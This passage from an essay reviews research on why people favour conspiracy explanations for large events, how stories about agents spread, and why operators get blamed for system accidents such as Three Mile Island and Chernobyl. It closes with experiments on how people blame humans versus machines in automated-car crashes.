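For a miss, the sum is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.6), or about 14 per cent. A perfectly rational reader would therefore differ by 19 percentage points between the two versions of the story. (A lone attacker is still the better guess after a death. With these success rates, a plot becomes the better guess only if more than a third of all attacks are plots to begin with.)

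The success rates are invented, and lone attackers could in reality succeed more often, since a plot has more members who can talk or get caught. But readers' answers make sense as long as they believe that plots work better. To test readers for bias, an experimenter has to make the event more serious without making it stronger evidence of a plot. For example, the shot could be the same in both versions, with a surgeon's skill deciding whether the president lives.

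*Consequence-Cause Matching* (LeBoeuf and Norton, 2010) reports a test of this kind, in which 74 students read that someone had assassinated the president of a small, peaceful country. A British newspaper then criticised the dead man, which set off protests and terrorist attacks against Britain. In one version, the British prime minister responded aggressively and started a world war. In the other, he responded peacefully and calmed things down. The prime minister's response had no bearing on who shot the president, but 76 per cent of those who read about the war chose a conspiracy over a lone gunman, compared with 54 per cent of those who read the peaceful version.

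The same pattern appeared in stories without assassins. In one, every animal in a zoo caught a disease, and the keepers either controlled it in time or didn't. Students were asked whether a newly arrived bear or a newly arrived rabbit had brought it in. The bear was blamed by 36 per cent when most of the animals died, but by only 20 per cent when most survived. That difference is hard to justify as sensible inference, because the number of deaths depended on whether the keepers controlled the disease in time, not on which animal brought it in.

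LeBoeuf and Norton also tested a real case, Kennedy's assassination. People who read that it had prolonged the Vietnam War were more likely to believe in a conspiracy than people who read that it had made no difference to the war (75 per cent against 64). This is weaker evidence of bias, because some popular theories say that people who wanted the war had Kennedy killed. Learning that the death helped a suspect gives readers information about motive, which detectives also use. PsyPost describes a study by Kovic and Füchslin in which readers of an article about a journalist were likewise more likely to suspect a conspiracy if the journalist had recently exposed government corruption.

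Most of these results barely reach statistical significance, and the Kennedy result narrowly misses it. So the bias is probably real but smaller than the percentages suggest.

*The Psychological Origins of Conspiracy Theory Beliefs* (Vonasch, Dore and Felicite, 2022) varied both the event and its official cause. In two experiments with 577 people, readers were most likely to doubt the official explanation and believe a conspiracy theory instead when the event was large and its official cause was small. The paper also examined 78 of the most popular conspiracy theories on Reddit and found that nearly all of them fitted this pattern. The Reddit count is weaker evidence, since popular theories are bound to be mostly about events that many people care about. *Some problems with particularism* points out that theories about minor events may well be more numerous, because there are so many more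 minor events. For example, people invented several in 2021 about the *Ever Given*, the container ship that got stuck in the Suez Canal.

### Popper, Pigden and Sarajevo

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper criticised what he called the "conspiracy theory of society", the view that explaining a war, a slump or a shortage means finding the people who wanted and planned it. He thought this view was a leftover from religion. In Homer, the gods arranged the Trojan War. Once people stopped believing in such gods, Popper argued, they held monopolists, capitalists or the Elders of Zion responsible for events instead.

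Popper accepted that conspiracies happen, but he thought they rarely turn out as planned, because other people react in ways nobody can fully predict. He also thought many social outcomes have no planner. For example, a man who urgently wants to buy a house in a certain district doesn't want prices there to rise, but his search tends to raise them. Popper thought the main job of the social sciences was to trace unintended results like this.

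Charles Pigden replied in 1995 that Popper had refuted a theory hardly anyone holds, that *every* bad outcome is a successful plot. Refuting it doesn't count against any particular accusation. History is full of coups, assassinations and secret deals, and even a failed plot can explain much of what happened next. Lewandowsky, Lloyd and Brophy (2018), in *When THUNCing Trumps Thinking*, mention two other philosophers who defend conspiracy theorising. M Dentith wants to judge each theory on its own evidence, and David Coady thinks conspiracy theorists do a useful job. Lewandowsky and colleagues themselves would look at how the theorist reasons. One bad sign, which Gagliardi describes, is treating all contrary evidence as part of the plot.

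Popper and Pigden could both have cited the murder of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo in June 1914 as an example of a real conspiracy. Several young men waited along the archduke's route with weapons that Serbian officers had helped them get. One threw a bomb that missed, and Gavrilo Princip later shot the archduke. Within weeks Europe was at war, which the young men had not planned. Anyone who inferred a plot from the size of the war would have been right that there was one, but the war's size was not good evidence for it.

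Pigden seems to me to be beyond dispute on the narrow point that conspiracies are common.

 But that gives nobody a reason to expect one behind a recession, where Popper's house buyer is usually the better model.

### Seeing intention in general

Some people may be quicker than others to see an intention behind anything. In *Intention Seekers*, Brotherton and French (2015) measured this tendency with twelve ambiguous sentences, such as "She kicked the dog" and "He set the house on fire". Participants wrote down what they pictured, then marked each action as deliberate or accidental. They also rated general conspiracy claims, such as the claim that someone is suppressing new technology to protect existing industries.

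People who interpreted more actions as deliberate tended to believe the conspiracy claims slightly more. The correlation was 0.22 among 86 students, so one measure accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. A second study of 86 people found a correlation of about the same size. It is unclear which causes which, since believing in conspiracies could also make people quicker to see actions as deliberate.

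A different questionnaire, on how far things like television sets have emotions, was a better predictor of conspiracy belief. People who gave higher ratings were considerably more likely to believe conspiracy claims, but no more likely to think that the dog got kicked on purpose, so the two questionnaires don't seem to measure a single habit of seeing minds. In 2016, Karen Douglas and colleagues also reported that people who attributed intentions to inanimate objects believed more conspiracy theories. This tendency helped to account for the higher rate of belief among people with less education.

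The evidence is weaker for the wider claim that conspiracy believers think nothing happens by chance. *Nothing Happens by Accident, or Does It?* describes three studies that found no link between conspiracy belief and a general reluctance to accept randomness. *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* also objects that questionnaires in this field tend to ask about claims with no evidence behind them. Someone who agrees with those claims may be credulous in general rather than especially drawn to conspiracy explanations.

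### Whether an enemy is a comfort

Daniel Sullivan, Mark Landau and Zachary Rothschild proposed in 2010 that people exaggerate the power of their enemies because it makes the world feel more manageable. Nobody can guard against every possible illness, accident and crime, but a person can at least watch an enemy and perhaps beat him.

They reported four studies. In the first, people who generally felt little control over their lives thought a personal enemy had more influence after a reminder of such hazards. In the second, a threat to people's sense of control strengthened their belief that a political enemy was conspiring. In the third, people were especially likely to see an enemy's influence in their lives when society seemed disorderly. In the fourth, people whose sense of control was threatened felt more in control and saw less danger elsewhere after thinking about an enemy whose power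 was unclear. *Searching for the root of all evil*, a later chapter on the theory, adds that enemies help people maintain a valued identity and keep thoughts of death away.

Later tests found little evidence for one part of this explanation, that feeling a lack of control leads people to believe conspiracy theories. *Does lack of control lead to conspiracy beliefs?* (Stojanov and Halberstadt, 2020) combined published and unpublished studies and found practically no overall effect (*d* = −0.05, where 0.2 already counts as small). *Does Perceived Lack of Control Lead to Conspiracy Theory Beliefs?* (Stojanov, Bering and Halberstadt, 2020) reported six online experiments that tried to change people's sense of control, none of which affected conspiracy beliefs. People who felt less control did believe more conspiracy theories, as earlier surveys had found, but something else could explain that.

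A few results, however, do link a lack of control to conspiracy belief. In *The influence of control on belief in conspiracy theories*, Van Prooijen and Acker (2015) found that reassuring people about their control lowered their belief. PsyPost's *Perceived loss of control may lead to an increase in conspiracy theories* describes research on people affected by a tornado. They felt less in control, and this was associated with more belief in conspiracy theories about the weather, but the researchers could not separate cause from effect.

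The null results also cast doubt on a finding by LeBoeuf and Norton, who had students write about a time when life was either unpredictable or predictable and then judge the cause of a computer crash. Only the students who wrote about an unpredictable time matched the cause to the size of the consequences. The null results don't bear on the fourth enemy study, which tested whether having an enemy makes people feel safer, but a single experiment is weak evidence.

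Experience may influence conspiracy belief more than a passing feeling of helplessness does. CREST's *Meta-Analysis of Psychological, Cognitive and Personality Correlates* found that the need for control had only a small association with conspiracy belief, while feeling discriminated against had the strongest. This association need not reflect bias. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service watched hundreds of black men in Alabama go untreated for syphilis while deceiving them about their care. Someone who grew up knowing this might reasonably give conspiracy explanations a higher starting probability than other people would.

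### An epidemic and a crash

An epidemic is an almost ideal case for proportionality bias because its official cause is tiny. If one person catches a new virus and the number of infections doubles every three days, more than a million people will have caught it after two months. The growth rate produces that number however the first person got infected. So the death toll is almost no evidence of whether anyone released the virus on purpose, unless a designed virus would spread faster. Vonasch and colleagues use viruses as an example of why some conspiracy theories may be inevitable.

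Leverage also multiplied the effect of small losses in the crash of 2008. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission noted that some investment banks had as little as one dollar of capital for every forty dollars of assets, so a fall of less than 3 per cent in asset values could wipe out a firm. But the commission's full explanation includes a housing bubble and years of reckless lending, which could satisfy a reader who only wanted a cause as big as the crash. Proportionality bias therefore doesn't lead to a villain by itself. It favours a conspiracy much more clearly when the rival explanation is one gunman or one bat than when it is an entire mortgage market.

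In 2015 four large banks pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to manipulate the price of dollars and euros. The scheme began in December 2007, while the mortgage market was collapsing, but it had almost nothing to do with that collapse.

People can also learn to expect small causes, at least for a few minutes. LeBoeuf and Norton showed some students a clip from *The Simpsons* in which a character travels back in time and keeps changing the future by doing trivial things. Others saw a clip about advertising. All then read about a student who lost a job because his computer crashed, and chose whether a malicious virus or a faulty fan had caused the crash. Among those who had seen the time-travel clip, 44 per cent chose the virus, compared with 59 per cent of the others, though a difference of that size could be chance. When asked whether their university should spend an imaginary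 $1 million on virus protection or scholarships, 22 per cent of the time-travel group chose virus protection, compared with 40 per cent of the others.

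## Why stories about agents spread better

An explanation that satisfies one person affects public opinion only if it spreads. To spread a story, people have to notice it, remember it and choose to pass it on, and a story can do well at one stage and badly at another. Kimmo Eriksson and Julie Coultas distinguished these three stages in 2014. In *Content biases in three phases of cultural transmission*, Stubbersfield (2022) reviewed the research on each stage, most of which is about memory.

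### What people notice

Threats and bad news attract attention. According to Stubbersfield, people generally find unpleasant images faster than neutral ones. They also believe statements about hazards more readily than statements about benefits, and consider people who mention hazards more competent. But people may spot unpleasant things early to avoid them, so quick attention doesn't necessarily mean interest.

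Few experiments have tested which stories people want to hear. In one study from *Serial killers, spiders and cybersex* (Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn, 2015), 30 psychology students ranked six headlines based on urban legends by how much they wanted to read the rest. The headline about a killer ranked first, followed by those about cybersex and spiders. The other violent headline, about a gang, ranked fourth, significantly below the one about the killer, so including an attacker doesn't guarantee that people will want to read a story.

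*Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) analysed 43,932 headlines. Negative wording and words that refer to a social group each affected how much people read, and the two effects were additive. A headline that accuses a group has both features, which may help stories with villains get read, but many negative headlines about groups accuse nobody.

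### What people remember

The standard way to test memory for stories, which the Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett described in 1932, works like the children's game of Telephone. One person reads a text and writes down what they remember. A second person reads that version and does the same, and so on. The researcher divides the original into short statements and counts how many remain at each step.

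Passing a text along a chain of people makes small differences in memory easier to see. Suppose each person keeps 80 per cent of one kind of text and 70 per cent of another. The gap is 10 percentage points after one person and 17 after four, when 41 per cent of the first text (0.8⁴) and 24 per cent of the second (0.7⁴) remain.

Mesoudi and Whiten (2008) recount in *The multiple roles of cultural transmission experiments in understanding human cultural evolution* that Bartlett's texts quickly shrank to their gist as people retold them. Folk tales lasted better than his other material, and he thought this was because people already knew how such tales go. Yet his English participants dropped the supernatural parts of Native American tales or replaced them with something familiar. So a strange and powerful agent can disappear from a story if the people retelling it can't make sense of him.

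The study that writers cite most often on this subject is *A bias for social information in human cultural transmission* (Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar, 2006). It tested the theory that human intelligence evolved mainly to cope with other people. If intelligence evolved that way, people should remember social information best. In the first experiment, ten chains of four people each passed along three short texts. One was gossip about a student called Nancy, who is pregnant by her married professor. He had promised to leave his wife and now refuses to see Nancy. Another described Nancy's degree and career plans, and the third gave some facts about Denver. People passed on the gossip more fully and more accurately than the other two texts, which did about equally badly.

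That comparison was unfair, because only the gossip told a story. For a second experiment, with another ten chains of four, Mesoudi and colleagues rewrote the texts so that each was a sequence of causes and effects, and added a fourth:

| Type of text | What happens |
|---|---|
| Gossip | The professor abandons Nancy, so she tells his wife, who leaves him |
| Ordinary social contact | Nancy is lost, and an old man asks a bus driver the way to the swimming pool for her |
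| One person alone | Nancy's alarm clock breaks and she misses a lecture |
| Physical events | Dry summers cause forest fires, whose smoke adds to global warming, which makes summers hotter |

Readers retained more of both social texts than of the other two, and Mesoudi and colleagues found no significant difference between the story about the pregnancy and the one about the trip to the pool. Nobody in the swimming-pool story does anything wrong. The experiment therefore supports the view that people remember other people's dealings with each other, but it doesn't show that villains make a story more memorable. It also suggests that explanations of systems are hard to pass on, since readers lost much of the text about forest fires, which describes a feedback loop with no people in it.

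Later evidence complicates the comparison between gossip and ordinary contact. A reanalysis of the original data with newer statistical methods, *mesoudi2006_reanalysis.R*, shows that people recalled the gossip more accurately. *Fictional Stories Reveal Human Biases* (2011), an Edinburgh master's dissertation, reports a partial repeat in which 40 students remembered the gossip far better than the trip to the pool, which 11 forgot altogether. The professor who breaks his promise is the nearest thing to a villain in any of these texts, and he may have made the gossip more memorable. But the gossip also includes sex, a pregnancy and a ruined marriage, and a student might remember any of those without caring much about the professor's character.

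The dissertation also casts some doubt on whether a story needs two people. Students read texts in which Nancy, acting alone, either solved a problem (by borrowing a bike, for example) or failed to. More of both kinds of text survived than of the texts about forest fires, and those in which she succeeded did nearly as well as the gossip. One person who wants something may be enough, which fits the older experiments on goals and memory.

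One student misremembered the text about fires as an account of a single bad year, when the weather was dry, there was thunder and the trees burned. This left out the yearly cycle and its feedback. Another wrote that "nature finds it difficult to survive", which makes nature the one with the problem. None of the changes that the dissertation describes added an arsonist. These are a few examples from one small study, but they suggest that people can forget the system in a story without replacing it with a villain.

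Stubbersfield and colleagues came closer to testing villains directly, though that wasn't their aim. They passed urban legends along 20 chains of three people. Two legends were mainly about relationships, such as one in which a boss takes his secretary to lunch on his birthday. Two were about dangers, such as spiders, and two, about a killer and a gang attack, had both. For comparison, they also passed along a description of how Cheddar Gorge formed. People remembered the gorge worst and the legends about danger alone somewhat better. They remembered the relationship legends better still, and the killer and gang legends equally well, so an attacker added nothing to recall when a story already had people dealing with each other. With only two legends of each kind, this is suggestive at most.

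One of the changes does bear on blame. The gang legend ended by saying that the attack on a boy had "apparently" been part of an initiation. In most chains that word was gone by the second person, so a guess about the culprits' motive was now stated as fact, though the culprits themselves had been in the story from the start. Some people also changed "attacked" to "stabbed" or "murdered".

### Bad news and danger

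Even if villains have no special advantage in memory, they may still benefit from bringing bad news. In *The sky is falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues (2017) passed a story along 92 chains of four people, and its clearly bad events survived better than its clearly good ones. According to Cognition and Culture's journal-club summary of the paper, also titled *The sky is falling*, people increasingly interpreted the story's ambiguous events negatively as the chain went on.

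An event can be bad without being deliberate, but Knobe's experiments with the chairman showed that people are more likely to call a foreseen side effect intentional when it is harmful. A story that gets darker with each retelling might therefore also come to present the harm as more intentional. Neither set of experiments tested this.

Alarm can also grow without a villain. For *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues had people pass information along chains about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical used in consumer products. Facts were lost or garbled along the way, and one chain came to focus on breast-feeding, another on environmental damage and another on Greenpeace protests. The general impression that triclosan was or wasn't dangerous lasted, and it changed people's minds more than the details did. In simulations, that impression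 grew stronger still when the people in a chain already agreed with each other.

Worry about a risk can spread even when there is no culprit. Only one of those three examples involves protesters, and the other two have no one to accuse.

### What people choose to pass on

Laboratory chains leave something out, because people have to retell the story whether or not they want to. Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, compared memory and choice using the same texts. Each text came in two versions that differed in one detail, so that one was more negative, threatening or disgusting than the other. In the first experiment, 1,080 people retold them in chains of three. The negative and threatening versions survived better than the neutral ones, while disgust made no difference. In the second, another 1,200 people simply said whether they would share each text online. Now only the negative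 version had an advantage. (Most people didn't want to share any of it. They said yes about 27 per cent of the time if they could post anonymously, and 18 per cent if their friends would see it.)

Other experiments, described in Washington University in St. Louis' *New research by Blaine and Boyer in Evolution and Human Behavior*, found that people preferred sharing information about danger to sharing other bad news, even when the danger was extremely unlikely. Stubbersfield and colleagues also asked students which of the six legends they would pass on, and found no reliable difference between legends about relationships, legends about dangers and legends that mixed the two.

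The audience probably explains some of this disagreement. Stubbersfield's review cites work in which people preferred to tell strangers cheerful stories and kept the negative ones for friends. In another experiment, the preference for bad news disappeared when the listener was in the room. People who pass on a story also want to make a good impression, and an accusation can be a risky way to do that with someone they have just met.

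The risk is much smaller among people who already share an enemy. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, studied 563,312 social media messages about three divisive political issues. They counted words that are both moral and emotional, such as "hate", and found that messages were shared about 20 per cent more for each one they contained. At that rate, a message with three such words would be shared about 73 per cent more than one with none (1.2³ ≈ 1.73). The effect was stronger within liberal and conservative networks than between them.

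Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, challenged this kind of evidence with a deliberately meaningless factor they called "XYZ contagion", the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in a message. It predicted more sharing in four of the six collections of messages they examined, including tweets about COVID-19 and #MeToo. If a meaningless count can pass the test, then passing it is poor evidence that moral words make people share messages.

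Brady and colleagues may still be right, but this shows how easy it is to find correlations in huge, messy datasets. One partial remedy is preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis beforehand so they can't keep trying others until one works. Brady, Rathje and colleagues preregistered *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks*, a repeat of the original study with 849,266 messages. But preregistration can't show that a correlation is causal. For example, people who write angry tweets may also have more followers who enjoy them.

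Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed about 2.7 million posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. People shared posts about the opposing political side about twice as often as posts about their own. Each word that referred to the opposing side raised the odds of sharing by 67 per cent. Because odds differ from probabilities, one such word would raise a 10 per cent chance of being shared to about 16 per cent.

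Tilly's "Them" would score very well on this measure. But using a word for the other party isn't the same as accusing its members of causing harm on purpose, and these results are also correlations. None of this work includes the experiment that would settle the matter. Researchers would write two accounts of one disaster, one with a culprit and one blaming bad incentives, with the same damage and number of characters. They would then measure whether people read, remember and share the two equally. Acerbi's method of changing a single detail would suit this experiment well.

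### Witches

Belief in witches has had much longer to spread than anything studied in a laboratory. The Azande, who blamed witchcraft for the collapsing granary, also accepted ordinary causes such as termites. In *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937), Evans-Pritchard reported that if an elephant killed a man, Azande hunters called the elephant the "first spear" and witchcraft the "second spear", and said that together they had killed him.

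Witchcraft, the "second spear," also had a practical use, because it gave people someone to negotiate with. A family with a sick relative could put the names of people they suspected of ill will to an oracle, then ask the person it identified to stop. As part of the procedure, the accused would usually blow water over a chicken's wing as a sign of goodwill and politely say he had been unaware of doing any harm. So the Azande wanted someone who could stop the harm, but they didn't always insist that he had intended it.

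In *Magic, Explanations, and Evil* (2021), the anthropologist Manvir Singh compared beliefs of this kind across dozens of societies and argued that three processes shape them. First, people keep magical techniques that seem effective, and if magic can heal, it can presumably also harm. Second, they keep explanations of misfortune that seem plausible, such as that a neighbour with a grudge caused a child's death. Third, people who want to get rid of someone spread stories that make the target sound monstrous. Singh thinks this third process accounts for the most lurid parts of the belief, such as witches who eat children, because they go far beyond what is needed to explain an illness.

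Singh compared beliefs in the ethnographic record but did not observe them changing, so it is hard to say how much each process contributes. But the third process involves a motive almost completely absent from laboratory chains, since nobody who read about Nancy stood to gain from the professor's downfall.

In Strasbourg in February 1349, townspeople burned many of the town's Jews on the charge of poisoning wells, although the plague had not yet reached the town. Afterwards, the council cancelled the debts owed to the dead and divided the victims' cash among the craftsmen. A Strasbourg chronicler wrote that the Jews had been killed because of their money.

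## Why operators are blamed for failures of the whole system

An organisation can benefit from an accusation, as some people in Strasbourg benefited from the charge against the Jews. When a machine kills someone, the company or ministry behind it usually helps to explain why. It can replace or retrain an operator who made a mistake, but if the design is at fault, it may have to rebuild every machine of the same type.

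During the Second World War, pilots of the American B-17 bomber sometimes pulled up the wheels when they meant to raise the wing flaps. "Pilot error" was an accurate but incomplete explanation. Nautilus' *The Tricks Used by Pilots, Surgeons & Engineers to Overcome Human Error* describes how the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis solved the problem by changing the controls instead of the pilots. He attached a small rubber wheel to the wheel control and a flap-shaped wedge to the flap control, so pilots could tell them apart by touch.

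That case had one fault and a cheap remedy. It is much harder to say what went wrong when several things fail together.

### Three Mile Island

At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Backup pumps started, but no water got through, because someone had left two valves closed after maintenance. The water around the reactor core could no longer get rid of its heat, and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let off steam, as designed, and the reactor shut itself down. The valve should then have closed, but it stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water began to escape through it.

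In the control room, the light for that valve went out, so the operators thought the valve had closed. But the light showed only whether the control system was signaling the valve to open. That signal had stopped, so the light was working correctly.

The operators also had no gauge for the depth of water over the fuel. They relied on the water level in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the cooling system that normally contains some steam as a cushion. A high level there usually means the system has plenty of water. But the leak was at the top of the pressuriser, and steam forming elsewhere pushed water up into it, so the level rose while the system as a whole was losing water. The operators had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without the steam cushion a surge in pressure could damage the pipes. So they cut back the flow from the emergency pumps, which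 had started automatically.

This was the worst thing they could have done, but it was a sensible response to what their instruments showed. More than two hours passed before a newly arrived supervisor suspected the relief valve and someone closed another valve to stop the leak. Over half the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

The sociologist Charles Perrow made this accident the starting point for his book *Normal Accidents* (1984). His later summary in *Accidents, Normal* lists four failures: the pumps, the closed valves, the relief valve and its light. Operators could easily have dealt with any one of these alone. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Perrow called this kind of accident a *system accident*, because it comes from small failures that interact in a way nobody foresaw.

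Perrow may have made the Three Mile Island accident sound slightly less foreseeable than it was. Eighteen months earlier, the same type of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors warned colleagues that operators needed clearer instructions, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island in time. The presidential commission criticised the operators' actions, but it also blamed their training, the control room and the failure to learn from earlier incidents.

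### Complexity and coupling

Perrow thought two properties made a system prone to such accidents. *Interactive complexity* is the potential for parts of a system to affect each other in ways nobody planned or expected. Chemical plants have a lot of it because they may use waste heat from one stage to warm another, so a fault can spread by an unexpected route. On an assembly line, which Perrow called "linear", a fault in the middle affects the next station and is easy to see. *Tight coupling* means there is little slack. The steps must happen in a fixed order and can't wait, and there are few substitutes if something fails.

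| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| **Complex** | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft | Universities |
| **Linear** | Dams | Assembly lines, most manufacturing |

A university is complicated, but it can find another teacher or reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled, and its failure can kill thousands, but the cause is usually a broken component. Perrow classed mining, like dams, as linear, which fits the explosion fueled by coal dust at Upper Big Branch.

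Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled put operators in an awkward position. Tight coupling calls for central control and exact obedience, since there is no time for discussion, while complexity calls for people on the spot who can work out what is happening and improvise. Perrow doubted that any organisation could fully provide both. Whether operators obey or improvise, somebody can say afterwards that they should have done the other. At Three Mile Island, people blamed the operators for doing what they had been trained to do.

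The theory has critics. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'* points out that complexity and coupling don't produce accidents by themselves, since a plant also has both on the days when nothing goes wrong. *Beyond Normal Accidents* proposes a different systems approach to safety. Perrow himself noticed after the year 2000 that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought, because many computers failed at the change of date but the failures stayed separate.

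His claims about investigations were better supported. He wrote that investigators usually blame operators first, including airline pilots and ships' officers, and only occasionally move the blame up to management and design. He also noticed that if they find conditions A and B at the scene of an accident, they blame A and B, but nobody visits the plants that had both conditions and no accident, so they may miss a condition C that matters more.

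The psychologist James Reason, in *Human Error* (1990), distinguished *active failures*, which people at the controls make and which have immediate effects, from *latent failures*, which designers, managers and maintenance crews introduce and which may have no effect for years. An operator usually makes the last mistake before an accident, and that mistake is the easiest to find and the easiest to imagine not happening. In experiments, people who thought "if only" about an accident tended to focus on something a person did, and they then favoured remedies aimed at people.

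The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in these joints after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and carried on. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which a group gradually comes to treat a warning sign as normal because nothing terrible has followed from it yet. She found that people had mostly followed the existing rules, though she had expected to find managers breaking rules to keep to a schedule.

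### Chernobyl, explained twice

INSAG, an expert group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), published an explanation of the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986, and later revised it.

Soviet scientists presented their account in Vienna that August, and INSAG based its first report on it. That report, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), mentioned poor test procedures and the reactor's tendency to become unstable at low power, but it strongly emphasized that the staff had "deliberately and in violation of rules" withdrawn most of the control rods and switched off important safety systems.

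The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), known as INSAG-7, revisited the subject after two Soviet commissions had reported. Several of the actions first described as violations turned out not to have broken any rules.

| Accusation in 1986 | What INSAG-7 concluded |
|---|---|
| The staff ran the reactor below 700 megawatts of heat, which the rules forbade | No such rule existed, though there should have been one |
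| They disconnected the emergency cooling system | The chief engineer had authorised it for the test, and it did not affect the accident |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power, and the shutdown might well have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner |
| They left too few control rods in the core | True, but they probably did not know the figure at the critical time or understand its full importance |

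The instruments that calculated that last figure were about 50 metres from the control desk and took ten to fifteen minutes to do so.

INSAG-7 also described two design faults. The first involved the cooling water, which in this type of reactor absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Steam absorbs fewer, so under some conditions more steam means more power, which makes still more steam. The second fault was in the control rods. Each had a length of graphite hanging below its neutron-absorbing part, with water in the channel beneath. When a fully raised rod started to come down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and the reaction there sped up before it slowed down. The rods also took eighteen seconds to go all the way in.

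That night the staff were testing whether a turbine could supply power for a short time as it slowed down. The reactor had spent about eleven unplanned hours at half power. Its output then fell almost to zero, for reasons nobody has established. The staff could raise it only to 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700, and by then they had pulled out nearly all the control rods. They went ahead with the test anyway. When someone ordered an emergency shutdown, the rods went in together and probably helped destroy the reactor.

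People had known about the fault in the rods since 1983, when it appeared at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief design engineer told the other plants and said that changes would follow, but he made none. The Soviet delegation did not mention the fault in Vienna in 1986, and Western analysts seem to have been the first to suggest it in public. INSAG remarked that its first report would certainly have been different if it had known about the fault.

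INSAG still thought that the staff's critical actions were "most ill judged". It called it reprehensible that they had changed the test on the spot and that the rods had not been corrected. More broadly, it found that designers and regulators, as well as the plant, lacked a "safety culture", a term it had introduced in 1986. But in 1987 a Soviet court had convicted six men from the power station, including Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer in charge of the test, while none of the designers stood trial.

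The 2019 television drama *Chernobyl*, written by Craig Mazin, blames both an operator and the state. Dyatlov is the obvious villain. Hoping for a promotion, he bullies two frightened younger men into continuing the test. In the last episode, the scientist Valery Legasov explains the reactor to the court, then reveals the fault in the rods and blames the state for hiding it. The real Legasov did not testify at the trial. He had led the delegation to Vienna, and his character admits in court that he lied there.

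This is a good explanation of a systemic failure for a popular drama, and viewers who remember the cards have learned some real physics. But the series treats the two causes very differently. Viewers watch Dyatlov shout at people for much of an episode, while an expert has to explain the rods. The series also presents the rods chiefly as a secret that powerful men kept, so the design fault becomes the work of villains too. That is partly fair, since officials did keep it secret. INSAG-7 adds a more ordinary reason, the widespread view that the conditions in which the fault mattered would never occur.

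### "Human error" in the news

Few readers see a document like INSAG-7. They see a headline, which has room for one cause. In 2010 a Polish air force plane crashed near Smolensk, Russia, killing the Polish president and 95 other people. According to Communication Currents' *Why does it matter if the media say ...* (2012), an article on how news reports explain air crashes, investigators found that the crew had ignored warnings from an instrument that detects high ground, and that poor weather had contributed. One headline read, "Crew error led to Polish plane crash, Russians conclude."

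Small changes in the wording of a crash story can affect whom readers blame. *From Victim Blaming to Solutions* (2020) describes an experiment in which 999 people each read one of three versions of a story about a driver who hit and killed a pedestrian. The first followed common newspaper habits, such as writing that "a car" hit someone and hinting at what the victim should have done differently. The second focused on the driver. The third also focused on the driver, but described the crash as part of a larger pattern. Rutgers' *News coverage affects perceived blame in traffic crashes* reports that such edits can reduce blame of the victim and increase support for safety improvements. Focusing on the driver alone only replaces one person to blame with another, and readers needed to see the wider pattern before they had anything else to blame.

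Onlookers may also easily overlook circumstances. In *Influence of the Fundamental Attribution Error on Perceptions of Blame and Negligence* (2021), 360 people considered an imaginary car accident in either good or bad conditions. The conditions affected how much they blamed the situation when they were told to imagine themselves as the driver, but not when the driver was a stranger. People who read about a reactor accident may overlook the operators' circumstances in the same way, since hardly any of them have worked in the control room.

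An organisation that blames its staff takes a risk. *Psychology of Blame*, the aviation consultancy Aerossurance's summary of experiments, reports that people held an organisation more responsible for an accident when the stated cause was human error than when it was a technical failure. This makes sense, because a company chooses and trains its staff. Blaming human error may therefore protect a manufacturer better than it protects the employer.

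### Cars that share the driving

In a partly automated car, the operator may have very little to do until something goes wrong. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about imaginary crashes in which a car with two drivers kills a pedestrian. One drives and the other is supposed to step in if necessary, and either can be a human or a machine. If only one made a mistake, people blamed that one, whether it was the human or the machine. If both made mistakes, with the first heading for the pedestrian and the second failing to intervene, people blamed the human more than the machine.

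In the first study, people rated a machine that was driving 68 out of 100 for blame and responsibility when its backup was another machine, and 57 when its backup was a human, although it did exactly the same thing in both versions. In the first two studies, they rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine for the same kind of mistake. That gap fell to about 11 points when people read a mock newspaper article, and to under 3 in a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. People rated the human higher in every study, but the difference among the general public may be modest.

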